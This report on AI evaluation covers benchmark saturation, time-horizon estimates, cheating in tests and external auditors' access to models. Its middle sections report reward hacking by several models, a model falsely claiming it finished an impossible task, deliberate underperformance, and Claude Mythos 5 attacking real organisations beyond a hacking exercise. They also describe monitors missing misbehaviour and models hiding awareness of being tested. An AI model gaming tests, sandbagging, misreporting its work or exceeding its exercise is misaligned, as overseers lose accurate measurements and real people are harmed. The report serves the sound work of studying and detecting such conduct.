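### How quickly tests go out of date

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That score is Anthropic's own, so the two figures come from different testers. They imply an average gain of 3 points a month, compared with about 7 on SWE-Bench Pro.

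Stanford HAI reports that leading models gained 30 points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions meant to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. It also says that performance on SWE-bench Verified came "close to 100%" in 2025, but that is a percentage of the human baseline. According to OpenAI, the best actual score was still 80.9% in February 2026.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based benchmarks to find out how common saturation is and what causes it. Their measure compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the chance variation in that gap:

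*R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−*R*²)

The index is close to 1 when chance could easily explain the gap, and close to 0 when the gap is clearly larger than chance would produce. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high.

That count depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root so that the largest tests wouldn't dominate the results. This treats a test with 200 questions as if it had about 14. If the best model scores 95% on that test and the fifth-best scores 90%, the saturation index is 0.77, which is high, but using all 200 questions would make it 0.03, which is low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation category,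 although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is therefore better evidence of which tests are more saturated than of how many are no longer useful.

High saturation was more common among older benchmarks, at 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those less than two years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

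The study found no clear benefit from keeping questions private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. That is too few to dismiss private tests, whose main purpose is to prevent contamination rather than saturation. Tests written by experts seemed to last longer. The study gave ARC-AGI as an example, although models using a suitable harness have since come close to the maximum score on its latest version, ARC-AGI-3.

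METR's estimates have no maximum score, but they can still run out of tasks. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

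1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The estimate is well grounded if the set includes many tasks that the model usually fails. Suppose instead that the longest tasks take people 16 hours and the model solves 80% of them. If *b* is 1, the horizon is 64 hours, but if *b* is 0.5, it is 256 hours. No task in the set is long enough to show directly which is right, so the estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. Only longer tasks can fix this, and they are expensive because skilled people have to complete them first to establish how long they take.

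### What old tests can still show

A flawed test may still rank models correctly. The ranking on FrontierMath stayed roughly the same after Epoch AI corrected 42% of its problems, presumably because the errors had lowered all the leading models' scores. But a flawed test's ranking can't be relied on when models have similar scores. Truong and colleagues point out that removing the invalid questions from GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest.

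An older test can also separate models that a more demanding one cannot. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports that in March 2026, the five best models on SWE-bench Verified were only 1.3 points apart on that test but 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond. And if its questions are sound, a saturated test still shows that the models that pass it have mastered what it covers. A developer can keep running it to check that a new model hasn't lost an ability.

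Another approach is to combine many tests on a single scale. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page lists September 2026 results from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On the index's software engineering version, Fable 5.1 led Astra 167 to 164. A combined index depends less on any single faulty test, but it can't correct a fault that many of its tests share, such as contamination from public code. A two-point lead also means little unless the reader knows the margin of error.

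Changing the scoring rule can make easy questions useful again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four similar tasks, 544 in all. The tasks were simple, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, which would normally count as saturation.

The Google researchers' main measure is much stricter. They had each model answer every question six times and calculated the probability that four answers chosen at random would all be correct. One wrong answer in six reduces that probability from 100% to 33%. They then multiplied the probabilities for the four questions in a group, so a model gets full credit only if it answers all four questions correctly every time. On this measure, the five best models averaged 85.8%.

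| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct every time on all four questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points to 29.4 when a question counts only if all 16 answers to it are right. Scores would drop even more under this stricter measure if errors were random. With a 2.2% chance of error on each answer, Astra would get all 16 right on only 70% of questions. It actually did so on 92.4%, because its errors are concentrated on a few questions that it gets wrong repeatedly. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

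Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the seven models they used for selection had failed, so the low scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Three of the seven models came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, this selection would favour OpenAI, whose models took the top two places. The scoring rule counts refusals as failures, which lowered Opus 5.5's score by a further 4.4 points.

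The comparison also favors people less than the title suggests. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final groups correctly, below the best models' scores on a single try. The researchers did not test whether a person could get all 16 answers right, so the exam is better evidence that models differ in consistency than that they are less consistent than people.

The researchers also had trouble writing easy questions without faults. After they removed groups that people found too difficult, 251 were left, and their quality check removed 115 of those for ambiguity, wrong answers and similar faults.

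### Tests without an answer key

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified recommended tests with privately written tasks and trained human graders. It gave OpenAI's own GDPval as an example but acknowledged that this approach takes a lot of resources. Akhtar and colleagues suggest larger tests, regular replacement of questions and rules set in advance for retiring a benchmark. New questions can also leak or contain errors, so these measures need continual checking.

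A mathematics benchmark can work without an answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős, selected by the mathematician Thomas Bloom and unsolved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The first models tested could not have memorised solutions, because none existed, and the checker does not rely on a reference answer that could be wrong and lead it to reject a valid proof.

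Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Chance could easily explain the difference between two solutions and none, so the test is currently too hard to rank the leading models, which is the opposite problem to saturation.

The score also depends on the budget. In further attempts with more money and different harnesses, Astra solved three more problems, and each successful solution cost more than $300. Across all its attempts, Astra used over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Some results were consistent. For example, Astra disproved one statement in all six attempts, for between $47 and $271 each.

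Lean removes most of the doubt about whether a proof is valid, but someone still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly. Fifty of the 68 translations came from an existing Google project. Epoch AI used AI to produce the other 18 and is seeking expert reviewers for them. Writing a proof in Lean can also be far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could therefore find a proof and still score nothing because it used up its budget before finishing the Lean version.

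The protection against contamination will weaken as solutions found by people and models are published. Epoch AI can then leave out any problem solved before a model's training data ended and compare all models on the rest. But there are only 68 problems, so each removal makes the comparison less precise.

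## 2025 to 2026: models that exploit a test or notice it

A benchmark with sound questions and no leaks can still produce a misleading score, because the score also depends on how the model behaves during the test. In reward hacking, a model gets credit through a flaw in the task or scorer instead of doing the work. In sandbagging, a model deliberately does worse than it could. In evaluation awareness, a model recognises that it is probably being tested, and it may then act differently than it would in ordinary use. An outsider who repeats the test will probably see the same behaviour and get the same score, so a matching score does not rule out any of these problems.

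### Why GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from 13 hours to 6

METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's guide for outside testers.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how such a review works. METR runs the model six times on each task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. A few of these decisions can change the estimate a lot because METR has so few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the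 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more.

The reviewers first have to judge whether a run involved cheating. METR's definition covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows. Some cases are clear, such as extracting hidden code that contains the expected answer. Others depend on how well the instructions explain what is allowed, and METR believes the wording also affects how often models cheat.

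METR must then decide how to count the hacked runs. Suppose that in six runs of one task, a model succeeds honestly once, fails honestly twice and cheats three times. Its success rate on that task could be 17%, 33% or 67%. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon of a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three ways:

| Treatment of hacked runs | Success rate in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
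|---|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's standard method) | 1 of 6 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| leave out | 1 of 3 | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | 4 of 6 | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting hacked runs as failures probably underestimates the model in some cases, because it might have solved those tasks honestly. Leaving the runs out amounts to assuming that it would have done as well on those tasks as in its honest runs, which overestimates it if models cheat mainly on tasks they find hard. Excluding hacked runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

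METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals, which makes the highest figure hard to believe. Publishing all three still shows readers how much the result depends on how cheating is treated. OpenAI's guide recommends this kind of openness, including explaining which successes the testers disqualified and why.

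### Answers left in IQuest-Coder's test environment

IQuestLab, which develops open coding models, reported that IQuest-Coder-V1 solved 81.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. The technical review *IQuest-Coder-V1*, by aicybr, explains that the lab had used outdated copies of the test environment. These copies included each project's history after the bug report, where the model could find the project developers' fixes.

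IQuestLab had published the records of the model's runs, and outside users who read them noticed that the model was looking up later changes. The lab repeated the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%, a difference of 26 of the 500 problems. A rerun with the same outdated copies would probably have confirmed the original score.

Epoch AI guards against this in its own runs by deleting all project history from after the bug report and blocking access to the internet. These precautions block only the shortcuts that the tester has thought of.

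### Attempts to cheat are common

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that every model it had checked for cheating tried to cheat at least some of the time. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system within set limits. Common violations included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the exercise. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which the institute takes as a sign that training methods affect cheating as well as ability.

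The institute used a language model to read the full record of each run and count attempts to cheat. It had tested this monitor on cheating that people had already identified, but the monitor could still miss cases, so the counts are lower limits. Many of the attempts gained the tested model nothing. The institute's staff read transcripts before publishing any capability result, and they know of no published score inflated by successful cheating.

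Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for this work. Models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they said less than half the time that what they had done was wrong. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a related test by Apollo Research, in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

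### Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5

Reward hacking usually makes a score too high, while sandbagging makes it too low. Sandbagging matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score may persuade a company or government that a model is safe to release.

Apollo Research tests for sandbagging by giving a model a reason to do badly. In one condition, the model's input indicates that a high score might lead its developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. In the comparison condition, the model gets similar questions without that incentive. A model that does much worse in the first condition is probably sandbagging. Apollo's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 did this in 2025.

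GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of these tests. It answered every question correctly in two of them and scored 99.6% in a third, which gave it an incentive to score below 50%. But Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples with the incentive and none without it, so the incentive itself had evidently made the situation look like a test. In some samples, the model's reasoning explicitly identified the task as a test for sandbagging or deception.

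This leaves two explanations for the good result. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it recognised a test of honesty. Only 0.4% of the samples had wrong answers. Even if all of these were among the 48% in which Apollo saw no clear signs of awareness, the model was right in about 99.2% of that group. The second explanation therefore works only if GPT-5.5 also recognised the test in many samples where its reasoning gave little or no sign of it.

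### What a model's remarks about testing reveal

Testers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. In Apollo's full set of tests, this rate was 22.1% for GPT-5.5, up from 17.3% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.4. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in a test by the institute, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

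These rates can understate what models recognise. *Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned testing about 21% of the time, but when shown records of a test and of real use side by side, it picked out the test 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second task is easier because the model can compare two records and knows that one is a test. Neither figure shows how often the model suspects a test while working.

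The rates can also be too high. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes experiments by Needham and colleagues in which all the models answered "test" more often than was correct. A model that classifies almost every interaction as a test may behave much the same in tests and in real use.

A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is just as hard to interpret. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it less often. In a statement quoted by Forkast, Apollo warned that the model might be less aware of being tested, or that its awareness might only be less visible. Forkast concludes that the model had learned to keep its awareness internal, and cites as evidence that it reasoned about grading criteria more often than its predecessor. The testers could see that reasoning, so it is weak evidence of hidden awareness.

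### When awareness changes behaviour

The best way to find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour is to change that awareness and keep everything else the same. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, reports that removing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour. Similar experiments on eight open-weight models and four benchmarks found very little effect, so the result does not hold for every model and task.

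Awareness of a test can also accompany worse behaviour. In mid-2026, the UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its remarks about simulation may therefore have been excuses for the attacks rather than the cause of them.

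Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagree about whether this is due to improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

For auditors, a model's awareness of being tested matters little on an ordinary benchmark such as GPQA Diamond unless the model has a reason to sandbag, because recognising the test does not supply the answers. In tests of honesty or safety, however, good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model voices awareness of the test. Ivanov notes in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* that Apollo gave evaluation awareness as a reason why it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. But awareness alone does not show that a model has changed its behaviour or would misbehave elsewhere. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, bad behaviour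 remains important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it thought the situation was simulated.

### Different users, slightly different answers

A model may also respond differently depending on who seems to be asking. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, published a study of this effect, *User awareness in frontier models*. They gave Claude the same tasks from 280 apparent users: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The model's input included the user's email address and a short profile, as it can in Claude Code.

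The average effects were small but statistically significant. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a hard problem. It also graded another answer 0.11 points lower out of 10. A few names had larger effects. Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 5 points when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character. When the team tried her name on 24 models from six families, 22 reported lower confidence than with an ordinary user.

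These averages probably overstate the effect on a typical task. After a small pilot, Zhong and colleagues continued with tasks that had shown an effect and with Claude models that had shown some of the largest effects. They dropped several tasks that showed none, including one that asked Claude to judge whether other models had hacked a test. The study mostly measured what models reported about themselves, so it does not show that a benchmark score would depend on who ran the test. It is more relevant to safety tests with invented people and companies, which could miss behaviour that occurs only with real ones.

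Claude's reasoning seldom revealed the effect. It mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of the trials the team checked and the possibility of a test in 1.5%. When the researchers switched reasoning off, the shift in Claude's confidence about its own actions remained. Some older models mentioned the user more often, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, but Gemini 3.5 Flash still did in 63%.

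### Four ways to check behaviour

Reading transcripts is the most established remedy. It exposed the hacked runs of GPT-5.4 and IQuest-Coder, where the transcripts showed the model's actions. This review is slow, and is part of the reason METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks. The UK institute warns that pressure to work faster could leave too little time for it. Transcripts are less useful for detecting when a model recognizes a test but doesn't say so. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI caught it. If later models seemed much better behaved, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

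A second remedy is to make tests more realistic, so that the model is less likely to detect them. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took records of its employees' real coding sessions and had the new model continue them from partway through. A simulator supplied outside tools' responses, so that the model could not affect real systems. When GPT-5.4 Thinking was asked to tell the original session from the simulated one, it was right 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that is better at this task might still detect differences that GPT-5.4 Thinking missed.

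Auditors could also sample what models do in real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that auditors cannot rely on test environments alone and must observe models without the models detecting it. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling random interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

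OpenAI's figures support part of each argument. In its coding sessions, the second-highest of its four levels of misbehaviour occurred in about 0.01% of cases, so an auditor would need about 30,000 random samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. A person or monitor must also recognise the misbehaviour in the sample. When OpenAI removed the description of a known type of misbehaviour from its automated monitor's instructions, the monitor correctly rated fewer than half of the serious cases, although it still flagged 95% at a lower level. Sampling can therefore show whether test results carry over to ordinary use, as Chiodo wants, but it is an inefficient way to find rare failures and is less dependable for new kinds.

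The fourth approach is to examine a model's internal computations, and Apollo Research (2026) has argued for giving evaluators access to them. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to tell from a model's internal activity whether its input comes from a test or from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* applied this method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the signal grew stronger with model size. A probe can detect a distinction that the model never mentions, but it may be responding to superficial features such as the format of exam questions. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model. To learn whether that information affects the model's behaviour, researchers have to alter the signal and see whether the behaviour changes.

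## 2024 to 2026: what developers disclose and what outsiders may test

An outsider needs to know the settings behind a score to reproduce it, and usually also needs the transcripts to explain a surprising one. Developers decide how much of this to publish, as well as who may test a model before release, for how long and with what kind of access.

### What developers publish

Many developers release a technical report with a new model. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) studied 40 of these reports on models with public weights. In eight, the developers had rerun the comparison models under one set-up, as Mistral did for Mistral 7B. In 22, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports, so a single table could mix several prompts, harnesses and budgets. Only eight of the 40 reports included any third-party test.

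These counts describe several years of open models rather than current practice. Nine of the reports date from 2020 to 2022 and only two from 2026. The sample also left out 80 model designs whose documentation linked to no paper, and their developers may disclose even less. Two language models classified the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and no person had yet checked the results. The first two agreed fairly well on these questions, with a kappa of at least 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

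In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) looked for missing settings on a much larger scale, checking whether the records of about 102,000 published results gave the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. In June 2026 their database held 213 results for GPT-5, and 202 of them lacked at least one of the two settings. OpenAI had reported only 27 of the 213, so at least 175 of the incomplete results came from other organisations. Independent testers therefore often publish too little for anyone to check their work.

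Developers still did worse than outsiders in a direct comparison. The database had results from both for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, the outsiders' records had 16.6% of the basic fields filled in, and the developers' records had none. The zero may partly reflect how the database works. It draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, so it can miss a setting that a developer gave in a footnote or a separate document. But the check is also lenient, since a result can pass even if the reasoning effort isn't given.

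Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of all combinations, so readers have nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than the study's threshold of 5%. That share probably overstates the real disagreement. The threshold doesn't account for chance variation, and the software that matches benchmark names was right only 77% of the time in a sample of 200, so some of the scores compared may come from different tests. In one of the study's examples, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while the tester Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. But the two figures may not describe the same model or use the same scale, because Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes and Hugging Face's leaderboard displays rescaled scores.

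Developers have also become more secretive in general, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much they disclose. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Scores were lower for data sources, computing resources and effects after release, so the fall is weak evidence about test settings in particular. The average can also fall because the index adds companies or changes its questions, even if no company discloses less.

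### Reporting formats and what they can't fix

Reuel and colleagues also use the name Evaluation Cards for the reporting format they built on their database. A card shows a score with a description of the benchmark, the known settings and who reported it. It flags missing settings and conflicting scores. Researchers can see the technical details, while officials get a plain-language summary. The team fills in most of a card automatically, because earlier formats that relied on people completing forms seldom came into wide use.

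A card can show that a setting is missing but can't supply it. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a complete card as proof of a good test, although completeness measures only the documentation. The first version of FrontierMath could have had a complete card even though 42% of its problems contained errors. Cards also cover only what someone has published. Meta did not publish the scores of the 27 private models it tried on Chatbot Arena before Llama 4, so cards would not have revealed them.

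*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a format for reports by testers and auditors. Each report would state who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed their work. Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. Seven gave some information on access and resources, but none gave it in full. Three mentioned how people were selected or paid, but mainly people hired to provide human baselines rather than the testing team.

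These omissions matter most when a report says that testers found no dangerous ability. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have missed it because they had only three days and the model refused to answer their questions. An audit card would help readers judge which is more likely, but they would still have to trust that it was accurate. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that the cards would mean extra work for small teams already short of time.

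### Three levels of access

Better reporting only helps outsiders who can also test the model in the right way. In January 2026, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divided access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. They then combined these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

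| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What testers can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (black-box) | replies, written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards | system prompt, tools, list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | at least 20 business days | obvious weaknesses |
| 2 (grey-box) | token probabilities, control of sampling, fine-tuning | sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | at least 20 business days | more reliable estimates of ability, targeted tests of safeguards |
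| 3 (white-box) | internal computations, custom training methods | design of the harness, full internal reports and transcripts, details of training data | more than 20 business days | hidden abilities, possible sandbagging, whether internal records support the company's claims |

Deeper access, such as access to token probabilities, can make a test more precise. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and picks the right one 60% of the time. A black-box tester has to estimate that rate from repeated answers. With 10 answers, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 15 points, and reducing it to 5 points takes 96 answers. A tester who can see the token probabilities can read the 60% from one request. The advantage shrinks when the model reasons at length first, because the probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning, which can vary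 between attempts.

A model may do badly on a task because it lacks the ability, because its safety training makes it refuse, or because the prompt suits it poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, helps testers distinguish the first cause from the other two. If the model does well after a little training on similar tasks, it probably had most of the ability already. Testers can then better estimate what a determined user could get the model to do.

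For ordinary benchmarks, details of how a developer ran the test often matter more than access to the model's internal computations. An outsider could have explained the gap between o3's two FrontierMath scores using only information about the computing budget, harness design and preview model. Public weights give anyone white-box access, but not the prompts and harness behind the developer's published score.

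The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, distinguishes between checking a developer's own assessment, for example by replicating its tests, and testing the model with independent methods. Outsiders can run independent tests with little information from the company, but checking its assessment depends on records that it may withhold. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model in 2025, OpenAI assured it that the findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues class such an assurance as minimal disclosure, since the tester can't inspect the results behind it.

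### The argument over white-box access

In May 2026 Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, argued that black-box tests are no longer enough to judge whether a model might deceive its developers. A model may recognize that it is being tested, and a black-box tester can count this evaluation awareness only when the model mentions it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of its model Mythos Preview, in which probes of the model's internal activity found unspoken signs of awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model expressed in words.

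Testers also need deeper access to find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo removed remarks about being tested from o3's written reasoning, and the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. An outsider using the ordinary API can't make such edits.

Apollo asks that outside testers get the same access as a company's own testers, unless the company can show that the outsiders don't need it. For example, Anthropic has suppressed internal signals of a model's awareness that it is being evaluated in its own tests, and Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same, without necessarily having direct access to the model's weights.

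The o3 experiment is good evidence for letting testers edit a model's reasoning, but it did not require access to the model's internal activity. The evidence for giving testers that access comes mainly from Anthropic's internal work, where suppressing the signals somewhat increased certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, because it specialises in detecting deception. Its case is still strong for claims about a model's honesty, where a black-box result can be hard to interpret even after many repeats.

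Developers have several reasons to refuse access to outside testers. Charnock and colleagues explain that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and that access to gradients and internal activity could help someone reconstruct parts of the model or steal its weights. A leaked list of weaknesses in the safeguards would help attackers. Testers who work for several companies might accidentally carry trade secrets from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, often just before a release.

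Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks. Testers can send requests through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work in the developer's offices under a confidentiality agreement. Accounts can expire automatically, and logs can record what each tester did. They therefore consider level 2 "clearly within reach". Their case for level 3 is less certain because it relies on practice in other industries and on experiments with open models. As far as they could tell in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

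*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that testers also need secrecy, because they have to protect their held-out questions from the developer. ARC Prize, for example, can't fully hide its "semi-private" games from the companies whose models it tests. Technical methods could let each side keep its secrets during a test, but they are not yet efficient enough for routine use on large models.

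### A week to test a model

Outside evaluators often get little time with a model before its release. According to Charnock and colleagues, they had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. The EU's code of practice for AI developers describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations, so these tests did not meet even the time requirement of level 1.

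A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious problems, but it leaves little time to build a suitable harness, repeat failed runs, read transcripts or follow up a strange result. Apollo got such a result when it tested Sonnet 4.5. The model seldom deceived anyone, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Settling that question would take new experiments.

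Giving testers more time, such as four weeks before release, can delay the release. It can also mean that they test a version customers never get, because developers keep changing a model during its last weeks. The results may then not describe the released model, as happened with o3 and Llama 4 Maverick. Safety tests have the same problem if the company later retrains the model or changes its safeguards. Testers could reduce the problem by naming the exact version they used and repeating the most important tests on the released one. The developer would also need to keep the old version available so that testers could find out whether a different result came from the model or the test.

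### Testing without permission

Researchers without an agreement with a developer can test only what customers can use, and the terms of service may forbid the test. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) describes a review of seven leading developers' policies, none of which fully protected outside researchers. The terms did not allow people to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to look for threats to national security. Researchers who did so risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. At the White House in July 2023, many prominent companies had promised to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

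The proposed remedy is a safe harbour, a commitment not to punish people who test a system in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates called for one in an open letter in March 2024. They pointed out that many companies already protect people who look for security flaws in ordinary software, and that the US Department of Justice gives them legal safeguards. *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, published the same month by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, lists copyright and breach-of-contract claims among the risks to researchers and notes that several people had proposed a safe harbour. Many speakers at a workshop in October 2024 also agreed that testers need legal and technical protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

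A safe harbour would make little difference to someone running GPQA Diamond, because doing so breaks no rules. It would matter most for tests of safeguards, where a tester has to attempt what the terms of service forbid. The UK AI Security Institute could search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 because it was working with OpenAI, but most academics have no such arrangement. Companies have difficulty telling researchers from attackers because both may type the same requests. A workable safe harbour therefore needs some way to identify good faith, such as registering a study in advance or reporting flaws privately first. Even then, it would not give researchers access to unreleased models or internal records.

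### Models that outsiders never see

Some of the most capable models are used only inside the companies that built them. In October 2026, Gioino reported in *We can't trust them completely* that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning had warned that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Outsiders can't check how common this is. Public benchmark scores don't help, because they come from a different model or from the same model with different protections. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) therefore argues that audits should also cover models used internally.

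Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how much outsiders depend on what companies choose to reveal. Between late July and early August, it emerged that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, contrasts these cases with mathematical results that an OpenAI system produced around the same time. Those results came with proofs that other people could check.

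In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science* that August, the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify, because companies mostly keep the results of tests on unreleased models to themselves. Holz credits the three companies for reporting the incidents, but points out that outsiders could not have discovered, reproduced or verified them. The affected organisations might have noticed a break-in, but they could not have learned from it which model was responsible, what its instructions were or how often it had done the same thing in other runs.

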